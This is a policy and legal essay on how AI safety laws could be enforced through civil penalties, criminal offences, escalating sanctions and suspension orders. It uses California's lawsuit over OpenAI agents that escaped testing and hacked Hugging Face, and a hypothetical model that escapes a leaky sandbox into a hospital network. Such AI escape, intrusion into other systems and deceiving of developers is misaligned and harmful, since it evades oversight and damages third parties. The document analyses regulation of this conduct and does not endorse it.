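A company stands to lose more than the fine. A lawsuit takes up executives' time and can bring internal emails into open court. A finding that a developer broke its own safety framework could help victims sue for negligence and could worry customers such as banks. Investors might also demand a higher return for the added risk. For a developer that raises $50 billion, an extra tenth of a percentage point would come to $50 million a year. Bad publicity would cause some of this damage even if the law had no penalties, but customers and investors can rely more on a court's finding than on a critic's accusation.

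One investigation can also lead to others. In August 2026, Alabama began investigating whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). By November, at least eight states were suing the company over harm from its chatbot (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

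### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August. At the end of September he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Such a subpoena lets the state demand information from a company before suing it.

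OpenAI said at the time that it would provide information about the incident and the steps it had taken since. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI sent "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI did tell the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the state now uses that admission against it.

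Bonta sued on 16 November, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the hack. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unfair and fraudulent practices as well as unlawful ones. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning that it harmed a community or a considerable number of people, and the state argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

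The state is seeking a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. It has named two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and left room to add up to 100 more. If the court found that each of the two committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total only $400,000. But courts can count violations differently. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. If a court counted every customer who saw a misleading safety claim from OpenAI, the total could be far higher than any fine available under SB 53 for a single breach.

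The same uncertainty affects a lawsuit that Florida filed in June. According to the University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026), Florida wants up to $10,000 per violation, and its Attorney General has said the total could reach billions of dollars. He also wants the court to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, whereas California has not named any executive.

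California has also asked for injunctions, the return of any money or property OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, and disgorgement, which would make the company give up its profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It objected that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. No court has ruled on the state's claims.

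OpenAI has some grounds to complain that the state's lawsuit singles it out, but other companies face similar claims. The same month, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law, seeking an injunction but no penalties (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

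SB 53 was already in force in July, and its maximum penalty per violation is 400 times the one Bonta requested. Yet the caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute. The state did not base the case on SB 53's own penalties, though a violation of SB 53 could still support the case if it counted as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

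The likely reason is that SB 53 covers fewer incidents than its reputation suggests. It requires a company to report a loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. Breaking into another company's computers doesn't meet that test, although the incident might fall under another category, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. The Assembly's analysis shows that lawmakers deliberately narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm.

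SB 53 can still be enforced against a company that breaks its own framework. In September, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models. SB 53 handles this kind of breach best, because anyone can check whether a document is on a website.

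The lawsuit is therefore a good argument for keeping broad, older laws alongside specific new ones. Legislators did not have to foresee escaping AI agents when they banned unfair business practices. But a developer can't easily predict which tests a judge will consider unfair, or how the judge will weigh a test's social value against its dangers. Large penalties under such vague rules could discourage useful safety research, some of which involves testing dangerous models.

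### Whether fines become a cost of doing business

Many critics of civil penalties think that rich companies will simply pay them and carry on. One experiment suggests that a small fine can even make behaviour worse. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Israel, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness there roughly doubled, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently felt guilty about being late until the fine let them think of the extra childcare as a service they could buy. Managers at a frontier developer might similarly come to see a $1 million penalty as the price of releasing a model early.

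Daily fines are one way to discourage continued violations. Suppose a developer saves $200,000 for every day it puts off a required audit. Once it has incurred a single $1 million fine, it has no financial reason to hurry. If it expects to pay $1 million for each day, every further day costs it $800,000 more than it saves. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4*, part of a law on labelling AI-generated content, already treats each day in breach as a separate violation with a $5,000 penalty. SB 53's penalty section has no such rule, so a company that never published its framework could argue that it had committed only one violation.

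Daily fines work best for lasting breaches that officials can easily see, such as a missing document. They add little when the damage happens quickly. Under RAISE 2.0, for example, a first violation lasting three days would cost at most $3 million.

The European Union ties its fines to turnover instead. A fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days of that year's revenue, so it grows with the company. But the percentage applies to the previous financial year, so the fine lags behind when revenue grows very fast, as it has at frontier developers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times that of a year earlier. If a company's annual revenue grew at that rate, 3% of last year's turnover would be less than one day of this year's revenue. For a company with little revenue, the alternative maximum of €15 million matters more.

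Disgorgement takes away the profit that makes breaking the rule worthwhile, but it is too weak by itself because a company that escapes detection keeps everything. Suppose a breach earns $10 million and the state catches one company in five. With disgorgement alone, a company that breaks the rule still gains $8 million on average. To remove that gain, the state would have to add a $40 million penalty, because one-fifth of $40 million is $8 million. Profits from unsafe testing are also hard to measure. An experimental model may earn nothing during a test, and a court would have to work out how much of a later product's success came from the unsafe testing.

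A company that disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court, and the judge can keep raising the fines until it complies, so the company can't simply pay a fee and carry on. Facebook's case shows the strength and limits of this approach. In 2012 Facebook accepted a Federal Trade Commission order not to mislead users about their privacy. In 2019 the commission penalised it $5 billion for breaking that order, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year. Facebook's share price rose when the amount leaked, probably because investors had feared something worse.

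The settlement also required Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, to certify every quarter that the company's privacy programme complied with a new order. RAISE 2.0 would require a similar certification from a senior officer. In 2023 the commission alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had not fully complied with the new order either, which Meta disputed.

An injunction about AI testing would have to tell the developer what to do, and few judges know how to contain a model that can find unknown flaws in software. In August, the attorneys general of several states suggested a way around this by demanding that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to the hack until it showed that it could run them in a controlled way. They had no court order, but a judge could word an injunction the same way. The developer would then have to design the safeguards and prove that they worked, and every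 week this took would delay its next model.

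## The case for criminal sanctions

The simplest argument for criminal law is that nobody else can serve an executive's prison sentence. Shareholders pay a company's fines, and the executives who broke the rule may hardly notice. An executive with $20 million of shares in a developer worth $500 billion owns 0.004% of it, so a $1 million fine costs that executive $40, and a $1 billion fine costs $40,000. A bonus for releasing the model on time could easily be worth more. Companies also often insure their executives against personal lawsuits.

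A conviction also carries moral blame. An opinion article on Common Dreams, a progressive news site, compares AI companies that test dangerous models without proper safeguards to drunk drivers. Most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone, but the state still punishes them because they put other people at risk. Few people think that being willing to take the punishment makes it acceptable to drive drunk.

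Drunk driving laws punish a dangerous act whether or not it hurts anyone. The argument for this approach is stronger when the possible harm is enormous, because after a catastrophe an AI developer probably could not pay for the damage, and neither a fine nor a prison sentence would help the dead.

Civil penalties can also apply before harm occurs, but criminal law adds personal punishment and stronger investigative powers. California complained that its civil subpoena to OpenAI had produced little, whereas police with a search warrant can seize computers.

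### Five offences applied to one accident

Legislators can write a criminal offence for AI developers in several ways, which differ in what the prosecutor must prove. In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer called Larkfield is about to test a model that is very good at hacking. The head of safety emails the vice-president for research to warn that the isolated test environment leaked twice in rehearsals, and that an escaped model could reach hospital networks. Fixing the leak would take three weeks. The vice-president replies that the test should go ahead, and a junior engineer starts it. That week the chief executive, who has not seen the email, signs a statement to the regulator that Larkfield is following its safety framework, which requires a sealed environment. The model escapes and disrupts a hospital's computers for six hours, but no patient is harmed.

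The easiest offence to prove is acting without a licence. The prosecutor must show that the test needed a licence and that Larkfield ran it without one. The prosecutor usually doesn't have to prove what anybody knew, though the law might allow a due diligence defence. Without a licence, Larkfield would be guilty even if its test environment had been perfect. If it had a licence, the prosecutor would need a separate offence of breaking a licence condition. Britain uses offences like these for nuclear sites and, since the 2004 Act, for mortuaries. *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* describes a 2024 draft law that would have combined permits for AI developers with civil and criminal liability.

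Reckless endangerment is closer to what seems wrong about Larkfield's conduct. Under the Model Penal Code, a template many American states have drawn on, a person commits this offence by recklessly putting someone else in danger of death or serious injury. Recklessness means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that falls far below how a law-abiding person would behave. The email shows that the vice-president knew of the risk. The chief executive did not, and the engineer may not have, so both should escape conviction.

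The jury would still have to decide whether the risk was substantial. A one-in-1,000 chance of killing 5,000 people amounts to five deaths on average, which is a lot to risk to save three weeks. But Larkfield's lawyers would ask where the one-in-1,000 figure came from, and nobody would have a very good answer. The Model Penal Code treats the offence as minor, while the US Clean Water Act allows up to 15 years in prison for a polluter who knowingly puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

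Because the chief executive signed the statement, one possible charge is false certification. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify its financial reports. Someone who certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if they did so wilfully. Under a similar AI law, the prosecutor would have to prove that Larkfield's chief executive knew the statement was false, but the chief executive did not know this.

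Knowledge is hard to prove even with cooperative witnesses. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, of charges under Sarbanes-Oxley, even though all five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud. An AI law could make it harder to plead ignorance by also requiring the chief executive to certify that reports of failed tests reach the top of the company. A chief executive who had never set up a way for that to happen would then be knowingly signing a false statement.

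At Larkfield, an email shows who knew what, but often there will be no such email. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes a "responsibility gap" that arises when an AI agent does something criminal. The law does not treat the agent as a person with a guilty mind, and its developer and user may both truthfully say they could not have predicted what it did. Krook proposes, among other things, that developers face strict liability offences for public harm and systemic risks.

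American food and drug law already has a similar rule for executives, the responsible corporate officer doctrine. Joseph Dotterweich managed a company in Buffalo that shipped mislabelled and substandard drugs. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted him. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), without requiring proof that he knew about the shipments. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Court upheld the conviction of the president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, after inspectors had found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse. He had delegated the problem to subordinates despite having reason to doubt they were solving it.

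Under this doctrine, the prosecutor must prove that the violation happened and that the executive had the authority to prevent or correct it but failed to. An executive who could not have prevented it has a defence. Suppose the law made it an offence to test such a model in a leaky environment. Larkfield's chief executive would probably be guilty, because a chief executive can insist on seeing rehearsal results and stop a test. The vice-president would be guilty too, but the engineer, who had no authority over the schedule, probably would not.

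The sentences have been light. The supermarket president paid a $250 fine. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two executives of a company whose eggs had caused a salmonella outbreak. Courts have accepted convictions without proof of knowledge partly because the penalties are small, so a legislature could not safely attach a 20-year sentence to an offense that doesn't require such proof.

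Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, a prosecutor can establish the fault of the company itself by proving that its culture encouraged or tolerated the breach, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. Larkfield's two ignored leaks would be useful evidence. The case would be much stronger if managers routinely overruled the safety staff and earned bonuses for doing so. Such a conviction punishes only the company, though, so the shareholders pay again unless prosecutors also charge individuals.

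Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 takes a similar approach, letting a jury consider attitudes and accepted practices inside a company. The offence requires a death, so it would not cover Larkfield. The Act's supporters wanted it to reach large companies, but the first conviction, in 2011, was of a geological survey firm with eight employees.

### He Jiankui and the gene-edited babies

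The Chinese scientist He Jiankui showed what can happen when criminal law does not yet cover a new technology. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the following year. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already prohibited implanting embryos used in research, but they carried no criminal penalty.

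Prosecutors therefore charged him with practising medicine without a licence. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. According to the state news agency Xinhua, the court found that the three had forged ethical approval documents and that none was qualified to practise as a doctor. Three years was the maximum for the basic form of the offence. A longer sentence would have required proof of serious damage to a patient's health, and the twins' health was uncertain.

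The offence was meant to protect patients from unqualified doctors and did not address gene editing, so a qualified doctor who did the same thing might not have committed it. In December 2020 China's legislature created a specific offence of implanting a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal. It took effect in March 2021, with up to three years in prison in serious cases and up to seven in especially serious ones.

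An American prosecutor might have similar trouble with Larkfield. The main federal hacking law punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission, and nobody at Larkfield intended to enter the hospital's network. A specific offence would fill that gap. China could draft one more easily because implanting an embryo is a single physical act on a particular day, whereas there may be no such day when a model becomes too dangerous to have.

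He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and soon returned to gene-editing research. The health authorities had also banned him for life from work in assisted reproduction, and that ban may protect future children more than his three years in prison did.

### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Canada tried to create AI offences without waiting for a disaster. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill. Companies that broke its rules for "high-impact" systems could have faced administrative penalties or prosecution. A separate offence covered anyone who made an AI system available while knowing, or being reckless about whether, it was likely to cause serious harm. An individual could have been imprisoned for up to five years less a day, and a company could have been fined up to C$25 million or 5% of its worldwide revenue, whichever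 was higher.

The serious offence applied only if the harm happened, so it would not have covered Larkfield, which had not made its model available to anyone or injured a patient. Requiring harm gave up one of the main advantages of criminal law.

Canada's constitution was one reason for using criminal law. The provinces regulate most ordinary business, while the federal parliament controls criminal law, so federal drafters often present safety rules as prohibitions with penalties. This is risky. In 2010 the Supreme Court of Canada struck down large parts of a federal law on assisted reproduction because they went beyond criminal law and regulated medical practice.

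The law professor Kristen Thomasen told a parliamentary committee that the choice to rely on the criminal law power had distorted Canada's AI bill. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, she saw a tension between criminal penalties, which should require a high threshold, and the need to reduce as many of AI's harms as possible. She would have preferred to reconsider the act altogether. The bill died in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended Parliament, so no Canadian court considered whether the criminal law power could support it.

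### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the most severe American proposal on 3 September 2026. In a press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they noted that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their safeguards could not keep up with a model, and presented the bill as a way to hold the companies to those promises.

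The definition of superintelligence changed before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on 23 September. Their first summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, including any system that someone could easily modify to do so. The later version, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, covers only AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity.

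A second, much wider prohibition bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article that quotes the bill. The term covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. One is the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that others include deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

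The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). An administration that disliked AI could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, so the bill includes a licensing system as well as a ban.

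The penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, they cover "certain company decisionmakers" and individuals outside any company, who could go to prison for up to 20 years. At Larkfield, the vice-president might be guilty before the test began, because bypassing restrictions to hack into computers is another of the listed characteristics, and possessing such a model is enough. The chief executive might be guilty too, without having seen the email, just for knowing how well the model could hack.

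Recklessness is a low threshold for such a long sentence. The sponsors' comparison with nuclear weapons is inexact, because federal law sets a minimum of 25 years for making or possessing one, but the prosecutor must prove that the defendant acted knowingly. A 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress to ban exports of AI technology to China would also punish only people who acted wilfully.

Under the bill, companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* defines this as a legal action that dissolves the company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Dissolving a company would also punish employees and customers who had done nothing wrong. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002, and tens of thousands of people had to find other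 jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to revive the firm. Dissolving an AI company also raises the question of who gets its models. The bill would let the government seize assets and intellectual property connected with a violation.

The bill is unlikely to pass soon. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. It was still in committee in the autumn and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. In November Casar told an interviewer he wanted the next Congress to consider a "skinny bill" limited to AI that builds better AI, which he thought some Republicans might support.

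The technology think tank ITIF (2026) objected that a ban would delay medical breakthroughs and keep costs higher for American families. This objection is to the rule itself and would apply equally if the only penalty were a fine. The objection to the bill's wording is more relevant to criminal law.

### Vague definitions

American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague for ordinary people to know what they prohibit. The sponsors said in September that current models can automate research to build smarter AI, and Reason concluded that the bill would outlaw the systems frontier companies are developing today. Tom's Guide wrote that it would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi* reports that Caleb Max, who heads an industry group, told reporters that some executives might say they had already crossed the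 threshold, and that the penalties were poorly defined and probably unconstitutional. If people can't agree whether products already on sale would be illegal, the definition is too unclear to support a 20-year sentence.

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, defends one part of the definition, the test of whether a system could overpower the federal government, because legislators can use it without predicting how such a system would work. But nobody can safely run that test, and a company might sincerely believe that its model couldn't overpower the government.

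A better reply is that a criminal law doesn't have to depend on these definitions. The bill's own pause is defined by a number of computing operations, which a company can calculate before it starts training, and operating without a charter is easy to recognise. These clearer rules will sometimes miss a dangerous model or catch a harmless one, as the thresholds that Ball criticised did. Officials would therefore have to update them, and could publish each change before anyone risked prison for ignoring it.

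### Proof, scapegoats, flight and rare prosecutions

Even a clear offence can be hard to prove beyond reasonable doubt. Jurors would have to decide technical questions on which expert witnesses disagreed, and a wealthy defendant can hire good experts. Drafters can make proof easier by basing offences on simple facts, such as whether a company had a licence. An endangerment offence also avoids the causation problem that can defeat a negligence claim, because the prosecutor only has to prove that the company created the danger. Developers keep detailed records of their tests, so the evidence might be better than in most corporate crime cases.

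Prosecutors may charge junior staff because their actions are easier to prove. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The only person to stand trial in the United States was Mark Forkner, a technical pilot whom prosecutors accused of misleading the aviation regulator. A jury acquitted him in 2022. Many people inside and outside the company had thought he was taking the blame for his superiors' decisions.

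A legislature can prevent this by limiting an offence to senior people. Since 2016 Britain has had an offence for senior bankers whose decisions cause their bank to fail. The prosecutor must prove that the banker knew of the risk and fell far short of what anyone could reasonably expect of a person in that position. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison. An AI version could cover decisions that cause a serious danger to life. It would not apply to the engineer who started the test at Larkfield, though the vice-president might be guilty.

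Companies and researchers might also move abroad. Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. People facing charges can also flee, as Carlos Ghosn, the former chairman of Nissan, did in 2019. He escaped from Japan while awaiting trial and flew to Lebanon, which does not extradite its own citizens. Extradition also usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, so a researcher could work openly in any country that had not banned the same work.

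Frontier AI is harder to move than a researcher, because it needs huge data centres, specialised chips and a lot of electricity. A country can also prosecute its own citizens for what they do abroad, as Britain now does with organ trading. The superintelligence bill would direct American officials to seek international agreements, and a British MP has introduced a bill with a similar aim, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports. Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law. Without agreement among at least the countries with enough computing power, a determined developer could still move to one without such a law.

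Finally, prosecutors may hardly ever use the offence. Brandon Garrett, in *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), examined 306 agreements that let American companies avoid a conviction between 2001 and 2014. Prosecutors charged individuals in only about a third of those cases. Nobody seems to have faced trial for the British banking offence since it took effect, perhaps because no large British bank has failed in a way the offence covers, or because the offence is hard to prove.

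Supporters can reply that there are only a few frontier developers, so a single conviction would get the attention of every executive in the industry. That is plausible, but a prosecutor has to bring the first case, and is more likely to do so for a modest offence with simple facts than for one that carries a 20-year sentence and depends on the meaning of "superintelligence".

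## The case for escalating from persuasion to punishment

Some scholars think regulators can use both persuasion and punishment, starting with persuasion and keeping punishment in reserve. Prosecutors would find a first criminal case easier to bring against a company that had already ignored advice, a public warning and a fine.

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite call this arrangement an enforcement pyramid. The regulator starts with persuasion and moves to harsher sanctions if a firm does not comply. In their example, the steps after persuasion are a warning letter, a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and permanent loss of it. They drew it as a pyramid because they expected regulators to settle most cases at the bottom.

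### Why start gently

Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, had spent years watching inspectors in nursing homes and coal mines. Some nursing homes agreed to expensive changes even where inspectors never prosecuted anyone, while others exploited any leniency. He concluded that most executives care about both money and doing the right thing, and that conscientious managers make less effort after an inspector treats them as cheats. Friendly inspectors also learned more, because safety managers sometimes took them aside to show them a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix.

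Persuasion is also cheaper than litigation. But a regulator that only persuades will fail to make companies comply if they care only about money. Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls during the Second World War, thought that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. He thought the other 75% would probably obey, but only if the government credibly threatened to punish the 5%.

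### The repeated game

In 1984 the political scientist John Scholz modelled regulation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do badly if both cheat. Suppose a developer deals with a regulator every year and faces the following yearly costs.

| | Regulator trusts the developer | Regulator is tough |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | $3 million | $6 million |
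| Developer evades | $1 million | $5 million |

In any single year, evading is cheaper whatever the regulator does. But suppose the regulator plays tit-for-tat, trusting the developer in the first year and then treating it according to how it behaved the year before. A developer that always complies pays $3 million a year. One that always evades pays $1 million in the first year and $5 million in every later year. One that alternates pays $1 million in the year it evades and $6 million in the next, when it complies to win back the regulator's trust, for an average of $3.5 million a year. A developer that expects to deal with the regulator for many years therefore does best by complying, even if it cares only about money.

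The regulator's forgiveness matters as much as its toughness, because a developer that would face tough treatment forever has no reason to reform. The regulator also has to detect the evasion. If it never does, the developer pays $1 million every year.

### Why the top of the pyramid affects the bottom

Tit-for-tat gives regulators only two responses, and Ayres and Braithwaite thought they needed more. Some agencies can punish a company only by closing it, which is too drastic for most breaches, so companies don't believe the threat. Suppose closing a developer would cost it $5 billion, but the chance that officials would do it over a late report is only one in 10,000. The expected penalty is then $500,000. A $5 million fine that officials would impose half the time has an expected penalty of $2.5 million, five times as much.

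Small sanctions alone don't work either. If a developer gains $20 million by ignoring a rule and the worst possible outcome is a $5 million fine, it can ignore the advice and the warning, pay the fine and still profit. If continued refusal also brings a one-in-five chance of a suspension costing $200 million, the expected cost of refusing is at least $40 million, which exceeds the gain. The developer should then comply when an official first asks, without anyone having to impose the suspension.

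In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite called regulators with great but rarely used powers "Benign Big Guns". A study of 96 Australian agencies had found a group of them, including a central bank that could take over other banks but hardly ever did. The study could not measure whether these agencies got better results, and an agency that never uses its powers might just be weak. Braithwaite presented the theory as tentative, and in 2009 Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker found only modest support for it in a survey of large Australian businesses about their dealings with the competition regulator.

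Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed a second pyramid, for whole industries. The state first lets an industry regulate itself. If that fails, it moves to enforced self-regulation, in which companies write their own rules and the state makes them binding. If that also fails, the state writes the rules itself. California's SB 53, which makes developers' own safety frameworks binding, is close to the middle level. Japan's planned penalties would move it up a similar pyramid.

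### The Macrory review

Many British regulators could advise a company or prosecute it, with little in between. In 2005 the government asked Richard Macrory, a professor of environmental law, to review the penalties available to 60 national regulators and to local authorities. Macrory (2006) concluded in *Regulatory Justice* that regulators relied too heavily on prosecution. Prosecution was often disproportionate, and the courts' penalties often failed to deter companies or to reflect what they had gained by breaking the rules, according to Caithness Business' *Penalties Review* (2006).

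Macrory wanted regulators to be able to impose fines themselves, with a right of appeal to a tribunal, and to accept binding promises from companies to repair the damage. He also suggested new powers for the criminal courts, such as ordering a company to publicise its offence or give up its profits from it.

The government accepted all his recommendations, according to Fidderman's *Sanctioning change*, but did not carry them all out. The Regulatory Enforcement and Sanctions Act 2008 created the regulators' fines, undertakings and stop notices, but left out the profit orders. Ministers had to grant the powers to each regulator separately. The Environment Agency got some in 2010, but the Health and Safety Executive still relies on its older notices and on prosecution. Before imposing a fine under the Act, a regulator must be satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that the company committed the offence,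 so these fines lack the lower standard of proof that is usually an advantage of civil penalties. In 2012 ministers decided that regulators receiving new fining powers could use them only against businesses with more than 250 employees.

Macrory's report came out less than three months after the main parts of the Human Tissue Act 2004 took effect. The Act added prison sentences to one area of law, while the government was trying to rely less on prosecution in dozens of others. The approaches differed because doctors who ignored the 1961 Act had faced almost no consequences, whereas the businesses Macrory studied could face a criminal trial over fairly minor breaches.

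But the 2004 Act left the same gap that Macrory complained about. The Human Tissue Authority can advise a hospital, restrict its licence or refer a case to the police, but it cannot fine anybody. A fine would have been a more practical response to the many hospitals that merely handled consent badly.

### A ladder for reporting incidents

Suppose a law requires a frontier developer to report a serious incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. A regulator could enforce that duty in five steps.

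| Step | What the regulator does | Evidence it should have |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Explains the duty privately and sets a date for a full report | The report was late or incomplete, and nothing suggests that anyone was hiding the incident |
| Public notice | Publishes the breach | The company missed the new date or reported late again, and has had a chance to dispute the facts |
| Civil fine | Seeks a penalty for each day of delay | Records show that staff probably knew enough to report, and the company still did not |
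| Order to suspend the model | Stops its release or internal use until the danger has passed | Tests or logs show that the model could soon cause serious harm and that the current safeguards probably won't prevent it |
| Prosecution | Charges the people responsible, the company or both | Proof beyond reasonable doubt that someone deliberately hid the incident, falsified the report or defied an order |

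Take Larkfield, the hypothetical developer whose model disrupted a hospital's computers. If Larkfield reports the incident a week late because its engineers thought the reporting duty covered only injuries, advice should be enough. If it then reports a second incident late, that excuse is much weaker. If a manager tells the engineers to delete the logs, the regulator should refer the case straight to the prosecutor.

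Unlike the other four steps, a suspension depends on how dangerous the model is, not on how badly the company has behaved. Larkfield might report an escape within an hour and still need to stop using the model because it could escape again. Another company might lie about an incident involving a model it has since deleted, leaving nothing to suspend. Regulators therefore need to decide separately whether to punish the company and whether to suspend the model.

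The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July, already contains most of these steps. It has the same 72-hour deadline, with civil penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. If a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend it. A company that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years. The Secretary must specify in each order the conditions for ending it, and must lift the order once they are met.

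### Who should be able to stop a model

The American government has already forced a halt in access to AI models without a law designed for the purpose. Anthropic halted access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of new export controls and restored it on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called this a de facto licensing regime and urged federal legislation to replace such improvisation (LawAI).

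In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic was privately showing members of Congress its own draft bill. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that the draft reflected a framework the company had published in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

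Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that officials could do nothing about a model that might kill only a few people, and that the draft left out harms such as fraud. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the threshold of 50 people and $1 billion came from California law and that the company was open to changing it. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures but covers more kinds of danger, including chemical weapons and serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight.

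The bigger difference is that under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary acts first, with an order that takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this if the danger is too urgent. The first order lasts up to 45 days. The developer can demand a hearing inside the department, but it can challenge the order in court only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary issues a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed.

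Anthropic's draft would make officials persuade a judge first. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, complained that they would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes both Calvin and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who thought the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Bullock could see a case for limiting the emergency power if you didn't trust the president with it, because a president who disliked an AI company could easily abuse it.

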